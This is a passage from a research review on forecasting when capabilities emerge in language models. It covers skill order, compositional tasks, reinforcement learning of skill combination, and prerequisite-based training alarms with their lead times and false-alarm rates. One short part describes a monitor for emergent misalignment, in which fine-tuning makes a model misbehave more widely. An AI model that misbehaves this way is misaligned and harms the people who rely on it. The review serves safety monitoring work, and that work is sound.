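Liu and colleagues' method predicts learning curves without evaluating the held-out tasks during training, but it couldn't have given advance warning in the form they tested. To predict a composite's accuracy after 500 billion tokens, it needs the model's accuracy on the other tasks at that same point, when a developer could already test the composite directly. The smoothing also mixes in scores from later checkpoints.

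The vectors are a bigger problem because computing them requires a model that can already perform the held-out task at least occasionally. The paper uses one vector per task for the whole of training and doesn't specify which checkpoint it comes from. Only correctly answered prompts count towards a vector, so the researchers had to test a model on the held-out task to find prompts it answered correctly.

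The method could produce a real forecast with two changes. A developer could take the vectors from an early checkpoint, where the model answers perhaps one prompt in ten correctly, and take the other tasks' later scores from an older, fully trained model. Whether this would work depends on how early the vectors become informative and how closely the new model's scores follow the old one's, neither of which Liu and colleagues tested. Even then, the method could predict only the rise in accuracy after the first correct answer, not when that first answer would appear.

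### A stable order with random timing

A consistent order may be compatible with the random emergence times that Baherwani and colleagues found, partly because the two studies measured different things. Baherwani and colleagues timed when the answer to a single prompt emerged, while many of Liu and colleagues' tasks average over more than a hundred prompts. The average can rise at a predictable time even if each answer emerges unpredictably. Model size also matters, since most of Liu and colleagues' models were much larger, and Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquired abilities more reliably.

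Random timing also needn't change the order of skills that usually emerge far apart. Suppose chance typically makes each skill emerge up to twice as early or twice as late as usual, so that the logarithm of each emergence time independently follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ln 2. Two skills that usually emerge after 20 billion and 200 billion tokens would then swap places in about 1% of runs. If they usually emerge after 20 billion and 30 billion, they would swap in about a third. When tasks are equally hard, as in the synthetic parity task of Baherwani and colleagues, chance alone determines their order.

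If a training run is slow for every skill, the order in which the skills emerge doesn't change. A developer could therefore be nearly certain which of two skills will emerge first but have little idea when either will.

Predictions of individual words seem to have more regular timing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained more than a hundred models with up to 6 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. They followed the loss on individual tokens in fixed test passages and fitted an S-shaped curve to each:

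loss(t) ≈ b − (b − a) · σ(r(t − τ)).

Here *b* is the loss before the model learns to predict the token, and *a* is the loss afterwards. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, and *r* determines how steeply the loss falls. The token's learning time, τ, is the midpoint of the fall. In the examples shown from three runs with different seeds, the loss on a given token fell at about the same point in each run.

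The curves had similar shapes, but their learning times varied widely. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer were learned later, following a power law. Wang and colleagues closely reproduced how fast the overall loss fell from this distribution and a single typical shape. This is direct evidence from large models that a smooth loss curve can consist of many separate, fairly sudden improvements.

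Even the type of network seems to have little effect on the broad order in which skills appear. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared over 1,400 checkpoints of transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models all went through the same phases. Their predictions came to resemble the frequencies of longer and longer word sequences, for instance how often a word follows the previous one, then how often it follows the previous two.

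A word's overall frequency, its frequency after the preceding words, and its similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word-level predictions. The shared order of learning may therefore come largely from the statistics of language and not from particular circuits. A dangerous capability would be a very small part of what this kind of analysis measures, and could well be in the variation it leaves unexplained.

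Solving mathematics problems is closer to what people mean by a skill. According to Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, Shubhra Mishra and colleagues gave OLMo checkpoints mathematics problems, with two worked examples to show the format. In Liu and colleagues' summary of the study, mathematical skills emerged in an order that correlated with the human curriculum, although the training data came in random order. Schools teach easy material first and also teach prerequisites before the skills that need them, so the correlation could reflect either difficulty or prerequisites.

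### How the training data affect the order

An order learned from old models is useful only if it holds when the training data changes. Two of the models Liu and colleagues studied, Amber and Crystal, have the same number of parameters but very different training data. Amber was trained mostly on ordinary language, while Crystal was trained on much more code. The orders in which they acquired skills had a correlation of .87, higher than the average for all pairs of models.

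Cheng and colleagues trained three small models on about 2.5 billion tokens of artificial data, then on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The first model began with formal logic, where it had to produce the next step of a proof, such as deriving "Q" from "P implies Q" and "P". The second began with nested brackets and similar artificial languages, and the third with procedures such as sorting. A fourth model started directly on the web text. All four had 254 million parameters.

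Starting with logic made the later skills emerge much sooner. The logic model reached 80% average accuracy on 17 of the tasks from Liu and colleagues after 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model without artificial data. Its final accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the model without artificial data. Their losses on ordinary text differed by only about 0.01, so a developer watching the loss would hardly have noticed the difference. The model that began with brackets had the same final loss as the logic model but scored only 80.3%.

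The order in which the models acquired skills changed less than the speed. The orders for the three other models had rank correlations of .77 to .80 with the order for the model that had only web text. Among those three, the correlations ranged from .56, between the brackets and logic models, to .90, between the sorting and logic models.

Each comparison covers only 10 to 15 tasks, apparently those that both models learned. If so, tasks that neither learned can't have raised the correlations. But with 15 tasks, a measured correlation of .56 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .1 to .8, so the brackets and logic models may differ no more than the others do. Cheng and colleagues also did only one full training run of each kind, and one of the 17 tasks had only one question.

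A developer who had applied the web-text model's timetable to the logic model would have expected the skills much too late. The order in which the skills emerged would have been a better guide, but the developer couldn't have told from it how much training remained before the next skill.

Developers can also change the timing on purpose. Wang and colleagues used their measured learning times to give more weight to texts with many tokens that the model was about to learn, which made the test loss fall 11% faster. They did not measure the effect on the order of skills. But developers have a reason to adopt methods like this, and each one they adopt makes an older model's timetable a less reliable guide to newer models.

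None of these experiments greatly increased or removed the data for one particular skill, which is the change most likely to alter the order. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, a task's frequency strongly affected when small networks learned it. A developer who adds a lot of computer security data might cause a model to learn some security skills earlier without changing when it learns others. The correlations between general-purpose models can't rule this out.

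Different data can also lead to different circuits. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that transformers trained on two related tasks developed separate circuits for them when one task dominated the early data, but a shared pathway when both were equally common throughout. The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the networks and activation patching. An alarm that measures a particular circuit could therefore fail after a change in the data mixture, even if the new model learns the same skills in the same order.

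## From having the parts to performing the whole

A model can have every prerequisite of a composite capability and still fail at the composite. The simplest reason is that each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. If a task has *n* steps and a model independently gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Success at each step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
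|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

For a ten-step task, improving each step from 50% to 90% raises the success rate from almost zero to about a third, and improving each step to 99% raises it to about 90%. A developer who tests only the whole task would see little improvement for a long time and then a steep rise. Testing the individual steps would show improvement throughout, so this is the most hopeful case for early warning.

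### Slow parts and sudden wholes

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, proposed that this multiplication partly explains why abilities appear suddenly in generative models. They trained small image generators to draw a figure from a code specifying its shape, colour and size, with two options for each. The training images covered four of the eight combinations. The hardest test was to draw small blue triangles, which differed from every training image in at least two properties.

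After about ten passes through the data, the model still drew nearly everything in red, the most common colour. After about 20 passes, it could draw blue figures that differed from the training images in one property, and after about 40 it could draw small blue triangles. Okawa and colleagues scored each drawing by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. This score jumped, while a score that added the probabilities rose smoothly.

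The first score multiplies the scores for shape, size and colour. This is sensible, since a small blue triangle is wrong when the target is a small red one. But the jump came largely from colour, which the model had little control over until late in training. Once shape and size are near 100%, the product is almost the same as the colour score. Anyone monitoring colour would have seen it rise at the same time as the overall score.

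Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula for a task with *n* parts. If each part has a chance *p* of forming at every time step, and the model never loses a part, the probability that all of them have formed by time *t* is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With *p* at 1%, one part has an even chance of forming within 69 steps. Ten parts have an even chance of all forming within 269 steps, and a hundred parts within 495. Adding parts therefore delays the composite, but the delay grows much more slowly than the number of parts.

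This formula has no separate stage for combining the parts, so the model has the composite capability once it has learned all ten. An alarm triggered at that point would be too late. An alarm triggered by the fifth part learned would come about 230 steps before the tenth on average, with a standard deviation of about 120 steps.

A composite score can also rise and then fall. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed a simplified version of the drawing task. It found that a network can first approach the right output for an unseen combination, then turn towards the training examples with the strongest signal, and only later return. Tests on an image generator confirmed the pattern. The effect was strongest in simulations with few input dimensions and modest in those with many. A model could therefore pass a threshold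 early, lose the ability and regain it much later.

### The dispute about metrics

If strict scoring can make gradual progress look sudden, some reports of emergence may reflect the scoring more than the model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined emergence by comparing models of different sizes, and concluded that nobody could predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the sudden jumps in ability came from the researchers' choice of metric.

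Suppose the answer to a sum has five tokens and a model's chance of getting each one right rises from 50% to 90%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 0.5, while the chance of a completely right answer rises from 3% to 59%. With longer answers, the chance of a completely right answer rises more slowly at first and more steeply later. Schaeffer and colleagues found this kind of difference in the GPT-3 family, where exact-match accuracy on arithmetic seemed to jump but token edit distance (the number of tokens that would have to change) improved smoothly and predictably.

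One objection is that the smoother metric may not measure the ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Even if the metric doesn't measure the ability, it can still be useful for forecasting. If edit distance improves steadily while accuracy is still near zero, a developer can extrapolate from that trend.

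Another objection is that some jumps remain with continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored language model checkpoints on multiple-choice exam questions by accuracy and by two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities). On all three, performance began to improve only when the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the length and variety of the words a model produced, changed abruptly at the same point in training. Baherwani and colleagues, who transplanted attention patterns between checkpoints, also saw the probability of the correct token jump.

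The choice of metric explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly, but not others. A developer can check whether it explains a past case by plotting the probability of each correct token or step across old checkpoints. If that probability was rising while the strict score was flat, the developer could have extrapolated the trend. If both were flat, any warning would have had to come from inside the network or from other tasks.

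### When step scores predict the whole

For any task with a fixed sequence of steps, the following is exact:

P(all steps right) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Tests of separate skills don't measure how well a model uses those skills within the whole task. They give the model a clean starting point for each step, whereas in the real task it starts from whatever it has already produced and has a longer text to keep track of.

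Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much this matters. If every step succeeds with the same probability *p* and any mistake ruins the task, the length at which a model's success rate falls to *s* is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With *s* at 50%, a model that is 99% reliable at each step can manage 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable can manage 693. This improvement barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

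To test this, they used a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt lists common words, each with a number. At every turn the model receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering directly, even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without a mistake. By the formula, that corresponds to about 95.5% accuracy per turn, so its score on the first turn would have been a poor guide to its performance over many turns.

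Longer texts explain part of the decline. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and larger models without step-by-step reasoning were no less prone to it. Self-conditioning matters when a model could still recover from a mistake, because the first mistake makes further ones more likely. It can't explain failure on a task that a single mistake ruins, because the record contains no errors before the first mistake.

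Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this weakness. When asked to do several additions in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model based on it, completed more than 100 steps. In 2025, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. Such models had long been able to look up and add small numbers easily, so testing those two skills would have given little indication of the increase.

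Uneven difficulty across tasks makes the formula err in the other direction. If a model gets 99% of steps right in half of all ten-step tasks and 81% right in the other half, its average is 90%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 35% of the tasks. It actually completes 90% of the first half and 12% of the second, or 51% overall. A developer who relied on the average would underestimate what the model can already do.

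Retries can make an even bigger difference. At 50% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If the model can tell whether each step worked and try it up to five times, each step succeeds 97% of the time and the whole task 73% of the time. Without such checks, a thousand attempts at the whole task would produce at least one success only 62% of the time. The forecast therefore depends on whether the task gives feedback along the way and how many attempts the model gets, neither of which is measured by its scores on the individual steps.

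### Combination as a skill of its own

All of this assumes that a model at least tries the right steps in the right order. A model that doesn't might know both facts behind the Dallas question but fail to answer "Austin". In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" for the share of questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it can answer every part correctly. They found that writing out the intermediate steps narrows the gap.

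Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, that examples of the parts can even make it harder to perform the whole. They gave 12 open models prompts with made-up symbols for simple operations. For example, an asterisk before two words meant replacing each with its opposite, and a hash sign after them meant swapping their order. With both symbols, "Rich Humble" became "Proud Poor". The prompts contained examples of each operation by itself and, in most settings, a few examples of both together.

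More examples of the combination helped, as expected, but more examples of the single operations usually lowered accuracy on the combination. For one 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 7.5% on average when the number of examples rose from 2 to 30 per operation. The models often performed only one of the two operations, more often the one with more examples in the prompt. Inside three of the models' layers, attention hardly differed between single and combined questions. Explicitly labelling each example with the step it illustrated improved performance, so the models' main difficulty was recognising how the operations fitted together. However, these results concern skills that a model picks up from a prompt, and the models were mostly older.

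How the parts fit together also matters when models learn them in training. He and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model, which learned little about sequences from practising single operations, did worst when the task branched. To build one kind of tree, it had to work out several branches separately and then merge the results. It was almost perfect at the single operations with or without extra training, but after training on them alone, its accuracy on the full task quickly fell to nearly zero as the trees grew. Training on complete trees helped a great deal, though accuracy was still much lower on larger trees.

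Some skills combine more readily than others. In *OMEGA* (2025), models were trained on pairs of mathematical skills, with each skill taught separately. They often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed at problems that required both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), by contrast, a model practised writing programs that simulate moving objects, with one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving container. Its success rate on unseen pairs of complications rose from nearly zero to between 60% and 70%. The researchers suggest that a programmer can combine two simulations by merging their modules, while a mathematical problem may need a new idea to connect the two skills. If they are right, a developer has to know how skills fit together before inferring from a model's separate skills whether it can combine them.

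### Learning to combine by reinforcement learning

Much of current models' skill at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A solution with nine right steps out of ten gets no reward if its final answer is wrong. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from that problem under the usual methods.

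Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using invented functions that transform strings of letters. The model first learned each function through ordinary next-token training. Reinforcement learning on combinations of functions then taught it to apply one function to the output of another, including in pairs it had never seen together and in chains of more than two. Next-token training on the same data did not teach it to do this.

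Learning the parts wasn't enough here either. In a post on the work, Yuan and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but left it unable to combine them. Once it had learned to combine functions in one task, however, it could also combine skills in a different task without practicing combinations there, as long as it had already learned that task's individual skills.

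Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their problems used arithmetic with remainders, with arbitrary symbols in place of numbers. The model first learned from worked solutions, then practised chains of three to five problems by reinforcement learning. It improved substantially on these chains if the worked solutions had included chains of two, but not at all if they had included only separate problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results, and conclude that in their setting reinforcement learning extends an ability to combine but does not create one.

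*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a likely explanation for the disagreement: the outcome depends on whether the model ever finds a complete solution by chance. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. The test problems were sequences of two to four operations that included both kinds. Qu also gave some copies of the models 100 worked examples of such sequences before putting them through the same reinforcement learning as the rest.

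| Model | Each operation alone | Sequences, before and after reinforcement learning | The same, with 100 worked examples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100% | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% |

All three models scored perfectly on the parts, but before reinforcement learning none of them succeeded at the whole task in 64 attempts at each of 150 problems. Only one of them then learned the whole task. Qu later found in the records that this model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, it would fail all 9,600 test attempts about 64% of the time. A developer who ran the test could easily have concluded that this model was no closer than the other two to learning the whole task.

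Other copies of the models never practised the second operation by itself. After 300 worked examples of sequences, they scored 0% or 1% when asked to perform it alone, yet they occasionally used it correctly within a sequence. Reinforcement learning then raised their success on sequences to between 17% and 40%. An alarm that required both operations to pass separate tests would not have gone off while the composite capability was forming.

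Qu combines the scores on the parts by taking the lowest, because one unreliable part can hold back the whole. But Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that this score improves a forecast once a developer knows how often the model already produces complete solutions. That is a serious reservation about monitoring prerequisites at this stage, though the evidence comes from very small models and artificial tasks.

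Larger models also seem to learn a general ability to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports on models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, trained on mathematics prompts that chain two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, the smallest model scored 69%, compared with 40% after training on separate problems. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 80%, compared with 70%. The models had not trained on chains of three, so it is less likely that they had merely got used to the prompt format. But they could already solve many of these chains after training on separate problems.

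### Near and distant difficulty levels

A model that at first never solves a long task may still learn to do so by learning shorter ones. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse when this works. In their task, a model receives a starting state and a list of L changes to apply in order. Huang and colleagues assume the model can already apply any single change, and freeze the part of the network that does so. The attention layer has to learn which change comes next, and the model is rewarded only for reaching the right final state.

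Let Δ be the probability the model gives to the right next state, minus the probability it gives to an unrelated wrong one. Under certain conditions, the training signal from problems of length L is proportional to

Δ^L (1 − Δ).

The first factor is roughly the model's chance of getting the whole problem right, so for long problems it stays tiny until Δ is high. The second factor shrinks as the model has less left to learn. The table gives the product for three lengths.

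| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 0.00000000000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

(In the full analysis, Δ is lower for longer problems, because the right change competes with more alternatives for attention. The table ignores this.)

At first, only the five-step problems provide a usable signal. Training on them raises Δ, and the 15-step problems begin to contribute, followed later by the 45-step problems. Each length becomes learnable while the previous one still provides a signal, so progress is steady. If the data instead jump from 5 steps straight to 500, the signal from the long problems is only about 0.00007 even when Δ reaches 0.99, and the signal from the short ones is fading. The model keeps improving slowly on the short problems, which it has nearly mastered, but shows no visible success on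 the long ones until they suddenly become learnable.

Huang and colleagues prove that both patterns occur in their idealised transformer, depending on the ratio between neighbouring lengths. When the ratio is moderate, the wait between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next is comparatively short, but when it is large, the wait is much longer and a rapid rise follows. The theorems on k-fold chains of facts also showed that shorter chains make longer ones learnable, but in that setting the easier examples taught the model the facts themselves. In Huang and colleagues' setting, the model has every part from the start, and the examples only teach it to put the parts in order.

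A small transformer behaved much as the theory predicts. When trained on problems of a single length, it learned 5-step problems but made little progress on 15-step or 45-step problems. When trained on a mixture of all three lengths, it improved first on 5 steps, then on 15, then on 45. When trained on a mixture of 5 and 35 steps, its success on the 35-step problems stayed near zero throughout, even though they are shorter than the 45-step problems.

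Huang and colleagues then trained two language models to multiply whole numbers. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 training steps when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When trained only on five-digit numbers, it stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps, even though the written method is the same. The larger model, with four billion parameters, learned when trained only on four-digit, only on five-digit or only on six-digit numbers.

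They also trained both models on mixtures of lengths. For the smaller model, the closely spaced mixture had every length from three to nine digits, and the widely spaced one had only three, six and nine. With close spacing, accuracy on each length began to rise sharply soon after accuracy on the previous one did, and the models made some progress even on the hardest length. With wide spacing, the next length improved only after a long plateau, and accuracy on the hardest stayed at zero. The comparison is less fair for the larger model, because its widely spaced mixture went up to 18 digits and its closely spaced one stopped at 10.

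The difficulty of a combination depends on its structure as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model has to reach a target by combining given numbers. Models mastered expressions that divide the work evenly, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones. They had lasting trouble with expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), even though this example uses the same operations as the first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis varies only length, and that harder problems in practice may also need rarer skills, or planning and search.

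### After the last part has formed

Once a model has all the parts, tests of the parts can no longer indicate when it will perform the whole. In Qu's experiment, identical perfect scores on the parts were followed by success in some cases and failure in others. In the multiplication experiment, the same model with the same skills advanced steadily or stalled depending on which lengths its training data contained. Adding the missing lengths during a plateau might make the harder problems learnable quite soon, without any prior change in the parts.

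A developer can measure other things at this stage. The reinforcement learning data are known in advance, so the developer can check them for wide gaps between easy and hard tasks. A model is likely to succeed at short combinations before long ones, so the developer could test short ones regularly. Qu also proposes giving a model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If it usually succeeds from the halfway point but never from the start, it can already carry out a long stretch by itself. This test can reveal progress while the success rate on the whole task is still zero, but it requires a correct solution, and Qu has not yet tested whether the results predict when a model will complete the task without help.

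Keeping a dangerous task out of the reinforcement learning data may not prevent a model from learning to do it. In the experiments of Yuan et al., practice at combining skills in one task helped the model combine skills in another task, where it had learned them only separately. If that also happens in large models, training on harmless multi-step problems could teach a model to combine the skills it already has, and a dangerous capability could appear without the model learning any new prerequisite or practicing the dangerous task.

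## Lead time and false alarms in forecasts from prerequisites

Even if a prerequisite reliably appears before the dangerous capability, it gives a usable warning only if the gap between them is long and regular enough and false alarms are rare. Testing directly for the dangerous capability during training is a poor substitute because, as Barez and colleagues point out, results from intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model if a little more training can produce a new capability.

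### How to score a forecast

Howe, who forecast the emergence of induction in small transformers, measured lead time (the steps from alarm to event) and the false-alarm rate (the share of runs without the event that set off the alarm). The scoring also relies on four other terms:

- The event is the emergence of the capability. For induction, Howe measures how much better a model predicts a random sequence when it repeats. The loss has to improve by at least 2, which means giving the right token about seven times as much probability, at two tests in a row.
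- The alarm goes off when a chosen signal passes a threshold. The forecaster sees only the run so far and gets one alarm per run.
- Coverage is how often the event falls within the range of steps that the forecaster gave for it.
- In a blind test, the forecaster fixes every number in the rule before the test runs exist, then scores the results once.

An alarm can do well on some of these measures and still give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports on an alarm for emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on narrow data makes it misbehave much more widely. The alarm went off when the misbehaviour rate estimated by a statistical model passed 6%. Its false-positive rate was 2%, and all five false positives came from runs whose actual rate later passed 6%. But in the 24 runs where the alarm went off and the actual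 rate passed 6%, the alarm was early in 4, simultaneous in 16 and late in 4, so the median lead was zero. Such an alarm might replace a slower test, but it wouldn't give a developer time to prepare.

### Thirty runs with the same settings

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language in which passages repeat. Induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Since an induction head normally uses the output of a previous-token head, Howe set the alarm to go off when a first-layer head reached a previous-token score of 0.10, or roughly a tenth of its attention on the preceding token.

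Runs with earlier alarms almost always acquired induction earlier, with a rank correlation of .977. The lead ranged from 825 to 1,125 steps, with a median of 975, or about 15% of the training up to emergence. Without the alarm, a developer who knew the results of earlier runs would have had to allow for emergence anywhere in a span of 1,750 steps. The alarm narrowed that span to about 300 steps.

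The training loss ranked the runs equally well (a correlation of .977) when Howe picked the best threshold with hindsight. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it crossed the threshold 25 steps after the event. The loss reflected a change already under way. The models' copying also improved slightly before the sudden rise, but the timing of this improvement was unrelated to when induction emerged (a correlation of −.03).

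Howe used 15 of the runs to measure how far the lead usually differed from 975 steps, set a range around each forecast from that measurement, and tested the ranges on the other 15 runs. The ranges were meant to contain the event 90% of the time, and they contained it in all 15 tests. With so few tests, the true coverage could be as low as 82% (a 95% lower bound).

### Blind tests and public models

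Howe then froze the whole rule and tested it blind on two new sets of ten runs. The first set used a wider model and a language with less repetition, and all ten events fell within the forecast range. The second used a different artificial language, and nine of the ten events fell within the range. The median lead times were 1,012 and 988 steps. Each set also included three runs in which induction couldn't form, and none of these set off the alarm.

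Public models show the same order, but their checkpoints are too far apart to measure the timing. In the five sets of Pythia checkpoints that Howe examined, the previous-token score was 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, when induction was almost absent. Induction was fully present at the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens. OLMo-2 had a previous-token head after 1 billion tokens and induction by the next examined checkpoint, at 21 billion, so the gap could be anywhere from very short to almost 20 billion tokens.

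All five Pythia models crossed the threshold at the same checkpoint, so there were no differences in timing to forecast. Baherwani and colleagues studied ten runs per model size, each with a different seed. Those runs would help only if their checkpoints were close enough together to distinguish their emergence times.

The 70-million-parameter Pythia model also lost much of the induction ability it had gained. Its strongest induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time it had trained on 67 billion tokens. If monitoring stops once a capability has emerged, its result could therefore be wrong for the finished model.

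### Runs in which the capability cannot form

Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the capability never arrives. Ordinary failures are poorly suited to this because a run that stopped too early might have acquired the capability with more training, so an alarm may have been right. Howe therefore built blocked runs in two ways. Ten runs used a language with no repeated passages, so induction would never have helped with prediction. Five others used one-layer networks, which can't combine a previous-token head with an induction head.

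None of these 15 runs set off the alarm. The previous-token head did not form without repetition, though Howe had expected it to form and cause false alarms. Each token in this language depends only on the one before it, so looking further back than the current token helps a model predict the next one only when passages repeat.

In ordinary text, a previous-token head is useful even without induction. To reproduce this problem, Howe built a second, "trap" language in which the next token depends on the last two. The alarm went off falsely in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. The same circuit and threshold had produced no false alarms before this one change in the data.

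Before running the test, Howe had written down a fix that required the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying to be present at the same evaluation. The improvement in copying alone also caused some temporary false alarms, but the combined alarm caused none in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where induction formed, it ranked the emergence times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

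The combined alarm goes off when the later of the two signals arrives. In the trap language, the later signal was probably the improvement in copying, since a separate cause made the previous-token head form early. But in the first language, the improvement in copying didn't help predict timing, so a developer can't assume that a signal that predicts a capability's timing well in one dataset will do so in another. The combined alarm also requires the model to show a little of the capability already, which may not happen if the capability's score stays at zero until every part works.

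Howe also applied this scoring to 466 runs of small networks that grok, learning their training examples long before they can handle new ones. An alarm that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, without false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. Its lead collapsed when the training procedure changed, because the change disrupted the measurements that prevented false alarms. A simpler internal measurement kept a useful lead but was more prone to false alarms in runs that resembled successful ones.

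Another signal needed no knowledge of the task, which would make it attractive for monitoring unknown capabilities. It gave a lead of 34,200 steps in early tests but failed on new runs. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training procedure rather than the approaching ability.

### A lead proportional to training time

The fixed lead of about 975 steps also turned out to depend on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But in 80 runs across both languages and all the settings, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to emergence. The median was 84%, with a range from 74% to 90%. This gives the rule

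emergence time ≈ 1.19 × alarm time,

where the multiplier was between 1.11 and 1.36 in every run. An alarm on day 50 of a training run would predict emergence around day 60, and almost certainly between days 55 and 68 if the rule held.

Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so the 80 runs couldn't also test it. A third blind test used five new runs with a new learning rate, and all five events fell within the range, with multipliers between 1.16 and 1.23. Five successes out of five are still compatible with a true coverage of only 55%.

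Because the lead is proportional to the training time already spent, capabilities that emerge early give little warning. Induction emerges within the first 1% of Pythia's training, so the same rule would give a lead of about 0.1% of the run. For a capability that emerged near the end of a run lasting months, the lead would be weeks. Howe doesn't know why the fraction is so stable, but suggests that different things the network could learn compete for the gradient.

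These results all concern induction in small networks. Most of the worrying capabilities have no known precursor, and developers usually train a frontier model only once, so they can't measure the multiplier across similar runs.

### How often an alarm would be right

The combined alarm raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across all the experiments, but the true false-alarm rate could easily be several percent. If the true rate were *q*, the probability of seeing no false alarms in 33 independent runs would be (1 − q)³³, which is 5% when *q* is about 8.7%.

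Whether that matters depends on how rare the capability is. Suppose a developer monitors 1,000 possible capabilities, 50 of them (5%) eventually arrive, and the alarm catches all 50. With a false-alarm rate of 8.7%, it also goes off for about 82 of the 950 that never arrive, so only 50 of the 132 alarms (38%) are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of blocked runs.

| Blocked runs, none with a false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right at that rate |
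|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 17% |
| 33 | 8.7% | 38% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 84% |

These figures are pessimistic because the true rate could be far below the bound. Even at a false-alarm rate of 8.7%, the share of correct alarms would be 92% if half of the monitored capabilities arrived instead of 5%.

But the 33 runs include easy cases, such as the one-layer networks, in which a working alarm should never go off. Only ten runs used the trap language, which is closer to the conditions that cause false alarms in practice, so the first row may be a better guide than the second. Such calculations don't cover traps that nobody has thought to build.

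An alarm that raises the probability of the capability from 5% to 38% would justify more testing, but on its own it would be a weak reason to abandon an expensive run. Howe recommends that developers build their own libraries of blocked runs. But nobody will train 299 blocked copies of a frontier model, so developers would have to estimate the false-alarm rate from smaller models and assume that it carries over to larger ones.

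### Precursors of precursors

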